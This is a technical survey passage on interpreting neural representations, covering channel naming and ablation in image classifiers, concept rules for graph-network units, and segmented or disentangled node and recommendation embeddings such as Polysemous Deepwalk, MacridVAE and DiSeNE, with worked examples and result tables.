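A channel can match a concept without the classifier relying on it. Bau, Zhu and colleagues (2020), in *Understanding the Role of Individual Units in a Deep Neural Network*, tested this on a VGG-16 trained on 365 kinds of scene. Its last convolutional layer had channels that matched 51 object classes, 22 parts, 12 materials and 8 colours. They set channels to zero, one at a time, and measured how well the model still told ski resorts from other scenes. The four channels whose removal reduced accuracy most detected snow, mountains, houses and trees. Removing all four reduced accuracy on this task from 81.4% to 64.0%. Removing the 20 most important of the 512 channels reduced it to 53.5%, where guessing gives 50%. Accuracy over all 365 scenes barely changed, from 53.3% to 52.6%, when those 20 channels were removed.

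So the model relies mostly on a few channels to recognize a given class. But removing channels doesn't prove that their names are right, because a "snow" channel might really respond to any bright, smooth surface, and removing it might have the same effect. Models that generate pictures allow a more direct check, because the effect of removing a channel is visible in the picture. When the same team removed 20 tree channels from a generator of church scenes, more than half of the tree pixels disappeared, and the model filled in the parts of buildings that the trees had hidden.

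### Several meanings, missing concepts and weak activations

Network Dissection gives each channel a single name, even if several concepts pass the cut-off. Bau and colleagues show one GoogLeNet channel that is active on both horses and dogs, and another that is active on both white ellipsoids and jets. Units that respond to several unrelated things are called polysemantic. According to *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of research on how models work internally, later studies found that such units are common, partly because of superposition.

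One remedy is to allow longer names. *Beyond Top Activations* (2025) describes a successor method, Compositional Explanations, that searches for logical combinations such as "cat OR dog". Another is to split the unit. A unit's input is a weighted sum of the previous layer's values, so each strong activation can be traced to its source. In *DUNE*, Bağcı, Schiele and colleagues (2026) group the activations by source and divide the weights between the groups. For example, if a unit responds to dogs through one earlier unit with weight 2 and to violins through another with weight 3, it becomes two subunits with weights (2, 0) and (0, 3). The subunits add up to the original unit, so the model's output doesn't change. The method works on current models such as DINOv2, but it finds the groups using only the strongest activations, so a subunit's weaker responses may still be mixed.

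The names also depend on Broden. Zhou and colleagues point out that no channel can get the name "corner of a room", because the dataset has no such label, and that a detector for the legs of wooden stools would overlap too little with "chair" to pass the cut-off. Failing the cut-off is therefore weak evidence that a channel has no meaning. In another case, the method chose "chequered" for a channel that people had described as a detector for windows.

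Finally, a name describes only the top 0.5% of a channel's activations. Zhou and colleagues varied this share for two channels, one named after paintings and one after horses. When they included more activations, the best match for both was the colour brown. The 0.5% threshold brings out what is distinctive about each channel, but the rest of the model also receives the weaker activations, which "horse" describes poorly.

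A name that is too broad can also seem correct if it is checked only against the top images. *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (Oikarinen, Yan and Weng, 2025) gives the example of a unit that responds to pets, tested on images of two dogs, a cat, a bear, a monkey and a flamingo. If raters see only the three images that activate the unit, "animal" fits as well as "pet". Over all six images, IoU is 3/3 = 1 for "pet" and 3/6 = 0.5 for "animal". Of the 18 measures the paper examined, only five, including IoU, reliably penalised names that were too broad or too narrow. The human raters in the table above saw only top patches, so they may have approved names that are too broad. *Contrastive Semantic Projection* (2026) proposes showing similar images that barely activate the unit alongside the top ones, which leads to more specific names.

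### Searching for better axes

The rotation experiment left open whether better axes exist. Doumanoglou, Asteriadis and Zarpalas (2023), in *Unsupervised Interpretable Basis Extraction for Concept-Based Visual Explanations*, searched for them without labels. They reasoned that with good axes, only a few of the many detectors should respond to any one image patch. A patch of a red car, for example, shows a car and not a plane or the sky, and is red and not white.

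They give each new axis w a detector with the output y = σ((w·x − b)/M), where x is the patch's vector, b is a threshold, M sets how gradual the transition from "no" to "yes" is, and σ squeezes the result into the range from 0 to 1. Training starts from the original channels and rotates them to reduce four penalties:

- The first is high when a patch's total response is spread over many detectors.
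- The second is high when even the strongest detector for a patch stays far below 1. Without it, all detectors could stay almost silent.
- The third applies to detectors that respond to too few patches. Without it, one detector could claim every patch.
- The fourth favours a wide margin between clear positives and clear negatives.

The axes stay at right angles to one another. If the angle between the "car" and "red" axes were smaller, a car's vector would count as partly red whatever the car's colour. Doumanoglou and colleagues admit that this reasoning doesn't cover concepts that go together, such as a car and its door.

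After training, they used Network Dissection to name the new axes and compared them with the original channels on two totals. The first adds up the IoU scores of all the axes or channels, and the second counts each concept only once, at its best score. On ResNet18, the new axes scored higher on both totals. On VGG16, they scored higher on the first and about equal on the second. The comparison is not quite fair, because the new axes have learned thresholds, whereas the threshold for each original channel is fixed at its top 0.5% of activations, which limits its scores for common concepts.

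*Learning Encoding-Decoding Direction Pairs to Unveil Concepts of Influence* (Doumanoglou, Driessens and Zarpalas, 2025) presents a successor method that no longer requires the concepts' directions to be perpendicular and learns two directions per concept. The model adds the encoding direction to the vector when the concept is present, and the decoding direction is used to measure how much of the concept is there. Suppose that the encoding directions of two concepts are (1, 0) and (1, 1), and that a patch contains 3 of the first and 2 of the second. Its vector is (5, 2). The inner product with the first encoding direction, (1, 0), measures similarity and gives 5, which overstates the first concept. The inner product with the decoding direction (1, −1), which is perpendicular to the second concept's encoding direction, gives the correct coefficient, 3.

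The method also uses the classifier itself to guide the search. It moves a patch's vector to a point where all the concept detectors are undecided, and training then favours directions for which the classifier is undecided there too. The results for the 512-channel last layer of a scene-trained ResNet18 were:

| | Original channels | PCA | Learned directions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detectors | 414 | 180 | 407 |
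| Different concepts | 204 | 63 | 269 |
| Patches with at least one active detector | 49% | 77% | 86% |
| Average precision | 0.43 | 0.16 | 0.47 |
| Influence on predictions | 0.69 | 0.74 | 0.63 |

Average precision, which does not depend on the detector's threshold, improved only from 0.43 to 0.47, or to 0.51 in a variant of the method. Better thresholds therefore probably account for only part of the gain in the earlier comparison. Better axes than the learned ones seem to exist, but their average IoU is only about 0.1, far from a clean match with the labels.

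The last row measures how strongly shifting the vectors along a direction affects the predicted classes. Here the order is reversed, and the PCA directions, which are the least readable, have the most influence. On EfficientNet, another classifier, the difference almost vanishes (0.94 for the learned directions and 0.95 for the others). Even so, a search for readable directions may well miss the ones that most affect the model's predictions.

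### Naming the units of a graph neural network

The same idea works for graph neural networks. Each layer computes a vector for each node from the node's own features and those of its neighbours, so a unit has a value at every node, just as a channel has a value at every position in an image. *Global Concept-Based Interpretability for Graph Neural Networks via Neuron Analysis* (Xuanyuan, Barbiero and colleagues, 2022) compares the nodes where a unit is active with the nodes that satisfy a rule.

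Interpreting the units of a graph network doesn't require a labelled dataset like Broden, because a program can check each node against rules such as "has more than seven neighbours" or "is next to an oxygen atom". The program combines rules with "and", "or" and "not", keeps the best few combinations and extends those further. A rule's score is its IoU with the unit's active nodes, multiplied by the share of the unit's total activation that falls on nodes where the rule holds. Suppose a unit has the values 4, 3, 1, 0 and 0 on five nodes and is active on the first two, and a rule holds for the first, second and fourth. The IoU is 2/3, the share is 7/8, and the score is about 0.58. Network Dissection ignores activation below its threshold, but here the second factor lowers a rule's score if the rule misses much of that weaker activation. The threshold can also mark a different share of nodes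 for each unit, whereas Network Dissection uses the same share for every unit.

In a model that predicts whether a molecule causes mutations, one unit detected carbon rings and at least three detected NO₂ groups, both known signs of mutagenic compounds. In a model that classifies films as action or romance from the links between their actors, many units reached a perfect score of 1 with rules about the number of neighbours alone. One was active for nodes with at most seven neighbours and counted towards "action", while another was active for nodes with at most five and counted towards "romance". These rules describe the units accurately, but they hardly explain why such a small difference should separate the genres.

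For the molecules and for a set of online discussions, the units that mattered most to the predictions had middling scores, around 0.5. Longer training also made units harder to name. Of two equally accurate molecule models, the one trained for 100 rounds had much more interpretable units than the one trained for 400. These models had only three layers, and scores were lower in models with ten. Searching through so many combined rules can also find a decent match for a direction with no special role, so a random rotation would be a useful control here too.

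## Polysemous Deepwalk: one block of coordinates per role of a node

Even when single coordinates have no meaning, a block of coordinates, or segment, may have one. Segments are useful in network embedding because one position is often not enough to represent a node. Suppose a film viewer likes both comedies and horror. All vectors have length one, and comedies lie at (1, 0) and horror films at (0, 1) because few people watch both. If the viewer is placed halfway between them, at (0.71, 0.71), the inner product with either genre is only 0.71. It is 1 with any film at the viewer's own position, which could be a western the viewer would never choose.

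*Is a Single Vector Enough?* (Liu, Tan and colleagues, 2019) calls this problem node polysemy, by analogy with words such as "bank" that have several meanings. Its method, Polysemous Deepwalk, gives each node K vectors, one for each of its roles, or facets. The K vectors, joined end to end, form one long vector in which each facet has its own segment.

### Finding the facets

The method first estimates how strongly each node belongs to each facet, using only the links. Let A be the adjacency matrix, which has a 1 where two nodes share a link and a 0 elsewhere. The method looks for a matrix P with one row per node, K columns and no negative entries that minimises

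‖A − PPᵀ‖² + α‖P‖²

The first term is the total squared error, and the second keeps the entries small. In PPᵀ, the entry for two nodes is the inner product of their rows, so linked nodes need high values in the same column. Each column therefore tends to pick out a community. Dividing a row by its sum gives the node's facet probabilities:

p(k|v) = Pᵥₖ / Σ_c Pᵥ_c

Requiring nonnegative entries rules out most rotations of P. Without this constraint, those rotations would fit equally well, and the columns would be as arbitrary as Deepwalk's coordinates.

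### Choosing a facet in context

Like Deepwalk, the method then takes random walks and slides a window along them. Each window o contains a central node and its neighbours on the walk. The facet distribution of the window, p(o), is the average of its nodes' distributions. To choose a facet for a node v in this window, the method takes the smaller of p(v) and p(o) for each facet, rescales the results to add up to one, and draws a facet at random with these probabilities.

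Suppose a network of bloggers has three facets, which happen to match politics, sport and cooking. Ada's window contains three other bloggers, whose distributions over these facets are (0.2, 0.6, 0.2), (0, 0.8, 0.2) and (0, 0.6, 0.4).

| | Politics | Sport | Cooking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ada's row of P | 1.2 | 0.8 | 0 |
| Ada's distribution, p(v) | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0 |
| Window average, p(o) | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.2 |
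| Smaller of the two | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0 |
| Rescaled | 1/3 | 2/3 | 0 |

Ada is mostly a political blogger, but among these neighbours the method picks the sport facet two times out of three. It never picks cooking, although the window contains some cooking, because Ada's own share of that facet is zero. Liu and colleagues chose the minimum for this reason.

The method draws each node's facet separately. For Ben, the blogger with (0, 0.8, 0.2), the same calculation gives (0, 3/4, 1/4). Ada and Ben both get the sport facet with probability 2/3 × 3/4 = 1/2. In the other half of the draws, they get different facets, and training may then move Ada's politics vector towards Ben's sport vector.

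### A lower bound that makes training practical

Every facet of a node has two vectors, U for when the node is at the centre of a window and H for when it is a neighbour. If the centre i has facet k and a neighbour j has facet m, the model gives that neighbour the probability

exp(Hⱼᵐ·Uᵢᵏ) / Σ exp(H·Uᵢᵏ)

where the sum runs over all facets of all nodes.

The facets in a window are uncertain, so the natural objective is the logarithm of an average over every assignment s of facets to nodes, log Σₛ p(s) p(o|s). With six facets and nine nodes in the window, there are 6⁹ assignments, or about ten million. The sum inside the logarithm also makes it unclear how to apply negative sampling, the usual shortcut of comparing each true neighbour with a few random nodes instead of all of them.

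Liu and colleagues therefore maximise a lower bound, which follows from Jensen's inequality:

log Σₛ p(s) p(o|s) ≥ Σₛ p(s) log p(o|s)

The right-hand side is an average of ordinary SkipGram scores, so we can train the model by drawing a few assignments per window and making a normal Deepwalk update for each, with negative sampling as before.

But the bound changes what training rewards. Suppose two equally likely assignments predict the window with probabilities 0.4 and 0.1. If the second probability drops to 0.001, the original objective falls only from log 0.25 ≈ −1.4 to log 0.2005 ≈ −1.6, while the bound falls from −1.6 to −3.9. Every likely assignment therefore has to predict the window reasonably well, including those that give Ada and Ben different facets. This makes the facets correlated. Liu and colleagues want some correlation, because modelling each facet alone would lose information,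 but it also makes the segments less distinct.

### From facet vectors to segments

For classification, the method multiplies each facet vector by the node's probability for that facet and joins the results:

Ũᵢ = [p(1|i)Uᵢ¹, p(2|i)Uᵢ², …, p(K|i)Uᵢᴷ]

If Ada's three facet vectors are (2, 1), (−1, 3) and (4, 5), and their probabilities are 0.6, 0.4 and 0, the weighted, concatenated vector is (1.2, 0.6, −0.4, 1.2, 0, 0). The last segment is zero because Ada's cooking facet has probability 0. The probabilities are interpretable coefficients, but the vectors they multiply are specific to Ada, whereas in the scheme z = Σ pₖbₖ all inputs share the same basis vectors. The coordinates within each segment are as arbitrary as Deepwalk's.

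For predicting links, the method adds up the similarities of all pairs of facets, weighted by their probabilities:

similarity(i, j) = Σₖ Σₘ p(k|i) p(m|j) Uᵢᵏ·Uⱼᵐ

This sum equals the inner product of two averages, Σₖ p(k|i)Uᵢᵏ and Σₘ p(m|j)Uⱼᵐ. The link score therefore reduces each node to a single vector no longer than one facet vector. If the film viewer from the earlier example has facet vectors at (1, 0) and (0, 1), each with probability ½, a comedy at (1, 0) scores 0.5 and the western at (0.71, 0.71) scores 0.71, so the western again comes first. Taking the highest similarity over the facets would solve the problem, since the comedy would score 1. Park, Yang and colleagues (2020) note in *Unsupervised Differentiable Multi-aspect Network Embedding* that Splitter, which also gives each node several vectors, does this.

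### Classification and link prediction

Liu and colleagues tested classification on two networks, training the classifier on 80% of the nodes. One was a version of BlogCatalog with 5,196 bloggers, about half as many as in the original Deepwalk experiments, and the other had 7,575 users of the photo site Flickr. Polysemous Deepwalk and Deepwalk used the same total number of coordinates per node, with six segments of 35 against one vector of 210 on BlogCatalog, and five segments of 36 against one vector of 180 on Flickr. Polysemous Deepwalk generally did better than the other methods that give each node several vectors. Deepwalk's accuracy fell as the vectors got longer, while Polysemous Deepwalk's changed less. More facets also helped, even at a fixed total length.

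Larger windows improved Deepwalk but hurt Polysemous Deepwalk. Liu and colleagues suggest that a larger window reaches parts of the network with other facets, so its average becomes too even to show which facet is active.

They also applied the idea to two other models, using data on films that people had rated and images they had pinned. In these bipartite networks, every link joins a user to an item. PTE learns a vector for each node from individual links instead of walks. PolyPTE, its polysemous version, factorises the user–item matrix as PQᵀ, with P for the users and Q for the items, and draws a facet for each end of a link from the average of the two nodes' facet distributions. The other model is a graph convolutional network (GCN), a type of graph neural network. PolyGCN trains a separate GCN for each facet, splitting each link between them in proportion to P(i, k)Q(j, k). If a user's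 row is (0.9, 0.1) and a film's is (0.5, 0.5), 90% of their link goes to the first GCN and 10% to the second.

For link prediction, they hid one link per node (per user in the bipartite networks) and ranked the candidates. The hit rate at 10 is the share of hidden links that appear in the top ten. AUC is the probability that a hidden link ranks above a random unlinked pair.

| Network | Base model | Hit rate at 10: base | Hit rate at 10: polysemous | AUC: base | AUC: polysemous |
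|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BlogCatalog | Deepwalk | 0.253 | 0.234 | 0.950 | 0.957 |
| Flickr | Deepwalk | 0.195 | 0.210 | 0.912 | 0.928 |
| MovieLens | PTE | 0.040 | 0.067 | 0.832 | 0.892 |
| MovieLens | GCN | 0.039 | 0.050 | 0.813 | 0.863 |
| Pinterest | PTE | 0.007 | 0.062 | 0.703 | 0.919 |
| Pinterest | GCN | 0.028 | 0.036 | 0.721 | 0.801 |

The BlogCatalog result is mixed. Deepwalk also leads at cutoffs of 50, 100 and 200, by 0.764 to 0.737 at 200. Only the AUC supports Liu and colleagues' reading that Polysemous Deepwalk gradually overtakes Deepwalk further down the ranking, where a node's less typical links appear. Each facet vector here had 150 coordinates, as many as Deepwalk's single vector, so Polysemous Deepwalk had several times as many parameters to train.

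The gains over PTE are much larger. They must come from training, for instance from the facet probabilities, because PolyPTE does not keep a viewer's tastes apart when it makes a prediction. Its link score averages the viewer's facet vectors, which have 6 coordinates each, into one vector of 6, against 30 for PTE. On MovieLens, the factorisation alone reached an AUC of 0.865, well above PTE. On Pinterest it reached only 0.654, so the facet probabilities cannot explain the gain there by themselves. PTE was also a weak baseline on Pinterest, where a method adapted from word embeddings reached 0.838.

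Park and colleagues later ran the published code on twelve networks, giving each method 500 coordinates in total. Polysemous Deepwalk had a lower AUC than Deepwalk on all twelve. The difference was small for co-author networks but very large for the full BlogCatalog network (0.625 against 0.933). Their test was harder, because they hid half of the links and trained a classifier to recognise them. They were also promoting a rival method, asp2vec. Still, the advantage of several facets depends on the test.

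### Separate segments without tested meanings

All of these experiments measure prediction. Liu and colleagues argue that the segments make the representation easier to interpret because they follow facets that "could be associated with concrete meanings", but they did not test this. They could have checked, for example, whether each BlogCatalog segment predicts a different group of the bloggers' interest labels. Also, any name for a segment would really describe a column of P, which the method fixes before it learns any vectors.

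Park and colleagues criticise this early decision because it makes the final vectors depend heavily on the quality of the clustering. Their method, asp2vec, instead learns the facets during training. For each window, it compares the central node's vector with the average of the neighbours' vectors in every facet and selects the facet that matches best. It also penalises facet vectors of the same node that are too similar.

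Without the penalty, the facet vectors became highly similar to one another, and the AUC on BlogCatalog fell from 0.950 to 0.791. So giving a node several vectors does not by itself give them different meanings. Asp2vec also adds the average of its facet vectors to the central vector at the end, so the final representation has no segments to interpret.

### MacridVAE: intentions first, then single coordinates

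Recommendation raises the same problem, because one shopper may want both a phone and a shirt. *Learning Disentangled Representations for Recommendation* (Ma, Zhou and colleagues, 2019) presented MacridVAE, which splits a shopper's vector into K segments, one for each intention. It is also designed to give each coordinate within a segment its own meaning, such as the preferred size or colour.

MacridVAE learns a prototype vector for each intention and assigns every item to one intention based on its cosine similarity to the prototypes. It divides the similarities by 0.1 before turning them into probabilities, which raises the probability of the most similar prototype. With two prototypes, similarities of 0.8 and 0.5 give probabilities of about 95% and 5%. Cosine similarity ignores the length of the vectors. When Ma and colleagues instead used inner products, which depend on length, most items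 ended up with the same prototype.

The encoder computes each segment from the items the shopper has clicked that belong to that intention, and the decoder scores an item using only the segment for that item's intention. The film viewer's horror segment can therefore lie close to the horror films, regardless of the comedy segment. The model uses the stronger KL penalty of β-VAE to separate the coordinates within a segment.

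Ma and colleagues did examine what the parts mean. They collected clicks on items from seven categories of the shopping site Taobao and trained a model with seven intentions, without showing it the categories. They then plotted the item vectors in two dimensions with t-SNE, which tries to keep similar vectors close together. The plot looked much the same whether the points were coloured by intention or by category. This is encouraging, but the comparison is visual, and they had set the number of intentions to the true number of categories.

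To examine a single coordinate, Ma and colleagues started from an item and looked for a series of real items in which that coordinate rose steadily while the others stayed as similar as possible. They couldn't just decode the changed vector, as with β-VAE's chairs, because most points in the space correspond to no item. One coordinate ordered bags by size, another ordered them by colour, and a third ran from chicken to beef, mutton and seafood. They selected these examples and admit that not all coordinates are understandable.

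Dervishaj, Ruotsalo and colleagues (2025) used a score instead of pictures in *Are Representation Disentanglement and Interpretability Linked in Recommendation Models?* They grouped item tags or bookshelves into factors and treated a user as having a factor if at least half of the user's items belonged to it. They then trained classifiers to predict the factors from the user vectors and measured how much each coordinate mattered to each classifier. Disentanglement is high if each coordinate matters for only one factor. A segment about a single factor would score well, even though the factor uses several coordinates.

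MacridVAE gave the best recommendations on all four datasets, but on three of them it was less disentangled than PureSVD, a plain matrix factorisation. MacridVAE's disentanglement scores were 0.20 against PureSVD's 0.26 for Amazon CDs, 0.12 against 0.16 for MovieLens and 0.22 against 0.30 for Yelp. MacridVAE was ahead only for children's books, with 0.16 against 0.12. The factors used to measure disentanglement are rough, since nobody knows the real reasons behind people's choices, but these results give little support to the claim that MacridVAE recommends well because it separates intentions.

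Dervishaj and colleagues also report a strong correlation between disentanglement and interpretability. But they computed both from the same classifiers, without having people judge the coordinates. Their interpretability score rises when different factors depend on different coordinates, which is close to the definition of disentanglement.

### Segments in recent graph and recommendation models

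Later methods use the links to decide which segment of a node's vector to update. *Learning Network Representations with Disentangled Graph Auto-Encoder* (2024) divides the vector into K equal segments and assumes that if a group of neighbours is similar in one segment, the factor for that segment probably explains the node's links to them. In a friendship network, colleagues might be similar in one segment and classmates in another.

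DGCF, the method of *Disentangled Graph Collaborative Filtering* (2020), likewise cuts user and item vectors into one chunk per intention. It also uses indirect connections between users and items, which MacridVAE ignores. *A Worrying Reproducibility Study of Intent-Aware Recommendation Models* (Shehzad, Ferrari Dacrema and Jannach, 2025) found that a simple method based on short walks between users and items beat DGCF on all three of DGCF's original datasets. For Amazon books, the simple method placed 6.8% of the relevant items in the top 20, against 3.8% for a carefully tuned DGCF. Each of the other four intent-aware models in the study was also outperformed by at least one traditional method. Better predictions are therefore far from assured, so the case for using chunks has to rest on their value as explanations.

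In *Dual-Perspective Disentangled Multi-Intent Alignment for Enhanced Collaborative Filtering*, Zhang, Xia and colleagues (2025) use a single coordinate for each intention instead of a segment. Their model computes these coordinates from the similarities of users and items to a set of prototypes. It then multiplies the user's and the item's vectors coordinate by coordinate, and training rewards high agreement where the user chose the item. This ties each user coordinate to the matching item coordinate, but people still have to find out which intention each matched pair represents.

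Synthetic data allow a more direct test of what each segment contains. *Causality-Driven Disentangled Representation Learning in Multiplex Graphs* (2026) studies networks in which the same nodes have several layers of links. It divides each node's representation into a part that all layers share and a part specific to each layer. Its four artificial datasets have known sources of shared and specific variation. In one, all layers have the same communities, but each layer deviates from them in its own way.

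Separation may also be the wrong goal for some data. *Context-Aware Interpretable Representations for Retrieval and Graph Convolutional Network Classification* (2026) argues that forcing concepts such as "ocean" and "blue" to be independent can distort the representation, because they naturally occur together. Another option is to leave the recommender unchanged and fit interpretable directions afterwards. *From Knots to Knobs* (2026) does this with a sparse autoencoder, which represents each user vector using a few units from a large set. Many units matched recognisable concepts, although training used no item descriptions, and activating one of these units steered the recommendations towards its concept.

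## DiSeNE: one subgraph per coordinate of a node embedding

The segments in Polysemous Deepwalk correspond to a node's roles, but the coordinates within each segment remain arbitrary. *Disentangled and Self-Explainable Node Representation Learning* (Piaggesi, Panisson and Khosla, 2024) presented DiSeNE, a method that aims to give every coordinate a meaning. Each coordinate's meaning is a subgraph, which consists of some of the network's links and the nodes they join.

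### The links that a coordinate explains

DiSeNE scores a possible link between nodes u and v by the inner product of their vectors:

score(u, v) = Σ_d h_d(u) h_d(v)

Here h_d(u) is coordinate d of node u. The function σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ) turns the score into a probability between 0 and 1. Since the score is a sum, each coordinate contributes a term of its own. To see where a coordinate matters most, Piaggesi and colleagues subtract its average contribution over all links in the network:

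φ_d(u, v) = h_d(u) h_d(v) − (average of h_d(u′) h_d(v′) over all links)

The coordinate's subgraph consists of the links for which φ_d is positive.

Suppose A, B and C are all friends with one another, and so are D, E and F. C and D are also friends, which makes seven links. Let the vectors be A = B = (2, 0), C = (2, 1), D = (1, 2) and E = F = (0, 2).

| Links | Contribution of coordinate 1 | φ₁ | Contribution of coordinate 2 | φ₂ |
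|---|---|---|---|---|
| A–B, A–C, B–C | 4 | 2 | 0 | −2 |
| C–D | 2 | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| D–E, D–F, E–F | 0 | −2 | 4 | 2 |
| Average over the seven links | 2 | | 2 | |

Coordinate 1 stands for the group A, B, C and coordinate 2 for the group D, E, F. The link C–D has a total score of 4, as high as any other link's, but it belongs to neither subgraph because neither coordinate contributes more to it than to an average link. A link can also belong to several subgraphs if their coordinates are correlated. In the 2025 journal version, Piaggesi and colleagues therefore describe φ as a measure of marginal rather than exclusive responsibility.

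This calculation gives a subgraph for any coordinate of any model that scores links by inner products, but the subgraph may be hard to interpret. Rotating the six vectors by 45 degrees leaves all the scores the same, but one coordinate now stands for A–C, B–C, C–D, D–E and D–F, and the other for A–B and E–F, neither of which is a group of friends. As with β-VAE, the training has to favour the right axes.

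### Training coordinates that do not overlap

DiSeNE minimises the sum of three terms:

L = L_rw + L_dis + λ(1 − H/log K)

The random-walk loss L_rw makes the vectors reflect the network. It is close to Deepwalk's objective with negative sampling:

L_rw = −Σ log σ(h(u)·h(v)) − Σ log σ(−h(u′)·h(v))

The first sum rewards high scores for pairs of nodes that appear near each other on random walks, and the second rewards low scores for random pairs.

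L_dis penalises overlap between coordinates. For each node u and coordinate d, let F_ud be the sum of φ_d(u, v) over the nodes v in d's subgraph. F_ud measures how strongly u belongs to that subgraph. The penalty is the sum of the cosine similarities between all pairs of different columns of F.

To save computation, Piaggesi and colleagues leave out the average in φ and sum over all nodes. F_ud is then h_d(u) times a number that is the same for every node. This factor doesn't affect cosine similarity, so the penalty compares the coordinates' values across nodes. In the example, these values are (2, 2, 2, 1, 0, 0) and (0, 0, 1, 2, 2, 2), with a cosine of 4/13 ≈ 0.31. Moving C to (2, 0) and D to (0, 2) would reduce the cosine to zero, but the predicted probability of the link C–D would fall from 0.98 to 0.5, so training has to balance the two losses. The shortcut assumes that a network has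 far more links than nodes, but Cora, one of the test networks, has only about two links per node.

A coordinate that is zero for every node overlaps with nothing, so the penalty alone would allow empty coordinates. The third term prevents this. It adds up each coordinate over all nodes, converts the totals into shares, and computes their entropy H, which is highest when all K shares are equal. In the example, both shares are one half and the term is zero. If one coordinate were empty, the term would be λ. With shares of 90% and 10%, it would be 0.53λ. The term therefore also favours coordinates of similar size, even if the network's communities differ in size.

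The coordinates can't be negative, which rules out the rotated vectors in the example. The encoder receives only the links between nodes. *Disentangled & Self-Explainable Node Embeddings (DiSeNE)*, a short introduction to the method, argues that when a model mixes links with node attributes, many combinations of the two can lead to the same prediction, so several explanations seem equally plausible.

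### Measures of interpretability

Piaggesi and colleagues propose five measures:

- Comprehensibility compares a coordinate's subgraph with the network's communities. Precision is the share of the coordinate's positive importance that falls on a community's links, and recall is the share of the community's links that the subgraph contains. The score is the harmonic mean of the two (F1) for the best-matching community. If the two groups of friends are the communities, both original coordinates score 1, while the rotated ones score 0.14 and 0.40.
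- Sparsity is high if a coordinate's importance lies on few links. It is one minus the entropy of the importance, divided by the logarithm of the number of links. For importance spread evenly over three of seven links, it is 1 − log 3/log 7 ≈ 0.44.
- Overlap consistency is a correlation over pairs of coordinates. It is high if coordinates with similar values also have subgraphs with many links in common.
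- Positional coherence is high if nodes with a large value on a coordinate are close to its subgraph. Closeness to a node is 1/(1 + distance), so a direct neighbour counts ½. The measure divides the average correlation between value and closeness by the average for randomly mismatched coordinates and subgraphs. A result of 1 means that a coordinate fits its own subgraph no better than another one.
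- Plausibility requires a classifier trained on the vectors and a known reason for each correct prediction, such as a group that the researchers planted in the network. It averages how well the coordinates match that group, weighted by their importance to the prediction. If three coordinates have importances of 6, 3 and 1 and matches of 0.9, 0.2 and 0.5, the plausibility is 0.65.

### Scores on real and artificial networks

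The real networks were Cora (2,485 scientific papers that cite one another), Wiki (2,357 web pages), 4,039 Facebook users and 3,480 interacting proteins. All vectors had 128 coordinates. Piaggesi and colleagues tested DiSeNE with two encoders of one layer each, one fully connected and one that uses graph convolution. The baselines included a graph autoencoder, which also uses graph convolution, and DINE, which modifies existing embeddings. The average comprehensibility was:

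| Method | Cora | Wiki | Facebook | Proteins |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deepwalk | 0.363 | 0.356 | 0.602 | 0.281 |
| Graph autoencoder | 0.299 | 0.248 | 0.481 | 0.263 |
| Deepwalk + DINE | 0.511 | 0.496 | 0.813 | 0.569 |
| Graph autoencoder + DINE | 0.569 | 0.591 | 0.843 | 0.484 |
| DiSeNE, fully connected | 0.822 | 0.755 | 0.971 | 0.484 |
| DiSeNE, graph convolution | 0.834 | 0.762 | 0.967 | 0.515 |

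Two other baselines, InfWalk and GraphSAGE, scored about as low as Deepwalk. The graph-convolution version of DiSeNE also had an overlap consistency between 0.81 and 0.89, against at most 0.14 for Deepwalk. Its positional coherence was 5.3 on Cora but only 1.26 on the protein network, so on that network a coordinate's own subgraph is hardly a better guide to the coordinate's values than a random subgraph. The protein network is also the only one on which DINE had the higher comprehensibility.

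The Facebook network has 16 communities, and the vectors have 128 coordinates. An average score of 0.97 is possible only if nearly every coordinate matches almost an entire community, so many coordinates probably describe the same links, despite the penalty on overlap. These duplicates do not lower Comprehensibility, because it scores each coordinate separately. Network Dissection avoids this problem by counting the different concepts that a layer detects.

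To test plausibility, the researchers built artificial networks containing 32 cliques, groups of ten nodes in which every node is linked to every other. In one, the cliques were attached to a random network with a few very well-connected nodes. Plausibility for predicting links within the cliques was 0.17 with Deepwalk, 0.74 with Deepwalk and DINE, and 0.94 with DiSeNE. For predicting which nodes belonged to a clique, the scores were 0.15, 0.32 and 0.82. This is stronger evidence than the scores on real networks, because the researchers knew the right answer and tested the coordinates that a classifier used, although cliques are the easiest kind of community to find.

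Making the coordinates readable reduces accuracy only slightly. The table gives results for predicting hidden links, measured by the area under the precision–recall curve, which is close to 1 if true links rank above false ones.

| Method | Cora | Wiki | Facebook | Proteins |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deepwalk | 0.892 | 0.927 | 0.990 | 0.794 |
| Graph autoencoder | 0.911 | 0.950 | 0.994 | 0.916 |
| Graph autoencoder + DINE | 0.926 | 0.957 | 0.992 | 0.919 |
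| DiSeNE, fully connected | 0.856 | 0.911 | 0.977 | 0.884 |
| DiSeNE, graph convolution | 0.885 | 0.947 | 0.993 | 0.913 |

The fairest comparison is between the graph autoencoder and DiSeNE with graph convolution. DiSeNE scored 0.026 lower on Cora and at most 0.003 lower elsewhere. In protein classification, the two scored the same on two datasets, and DiSeNE scored about 6% and 4% lower on two others, which concern where in the cell a protein is found. These are each method's best results over several vector lengths, so the most accurate vectors may not be the 128-coordinate ones that scored high on comprehensibility.

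### DINE: new coordinates for a finished embedding

The same three researchers had earlier developed DINE with Avishek Anand. It takes finished vectors, for example from Deepwalk, and trains an autoencoder with one hidden layer to reconstruct them:

h(v) = σ(Wv + b), v ≈ W′h(v) + b′

Apart from the constant b′, this has the form z = Σ pₖbₖ. The columns of W′ are basis vectors that all nodes share, and the new coordinates h(v), which lie between 0 and 1, are the coefficients. As in DiSeNE, training also penalises overlapping and empty coordinates.

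DINE assigns a link to a coordinate if that coordinate contributes more to the link than the other coordinates do on average. It tests this by removing the coordinate and checking whether the average contribution falls. DiSeNE instead compares the coordinate's contribution to the link with its contributions to other links. If D in the example moves to (1, 1), coordinate 1 contributes 2 to C–D and coordinate 2 contributes 1. DINE now assigns the link to coordinate 1, while DiSeNE still assigns it to neither.

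*DINE* reports the following results for Deepwalk vectors before and after the conversion. AUC again measures link prediction.

| Network | Community score before | Community score after | AUC before | AUC after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Citeseer | 0.433 | 0.641 | 0.945 | 0.947 |
| PubMed | 0.422 | 0.605 | 0.964 | 0.933 |
| BlogCatalog | 0.432 | 0.590 | 0.756 | 0.747 |
| Flickr | 0.499 | 0.657 | 0.656 | 0.759 |
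| Wiki | 0.445 | 0.652 | 0.848 | 0.905 |

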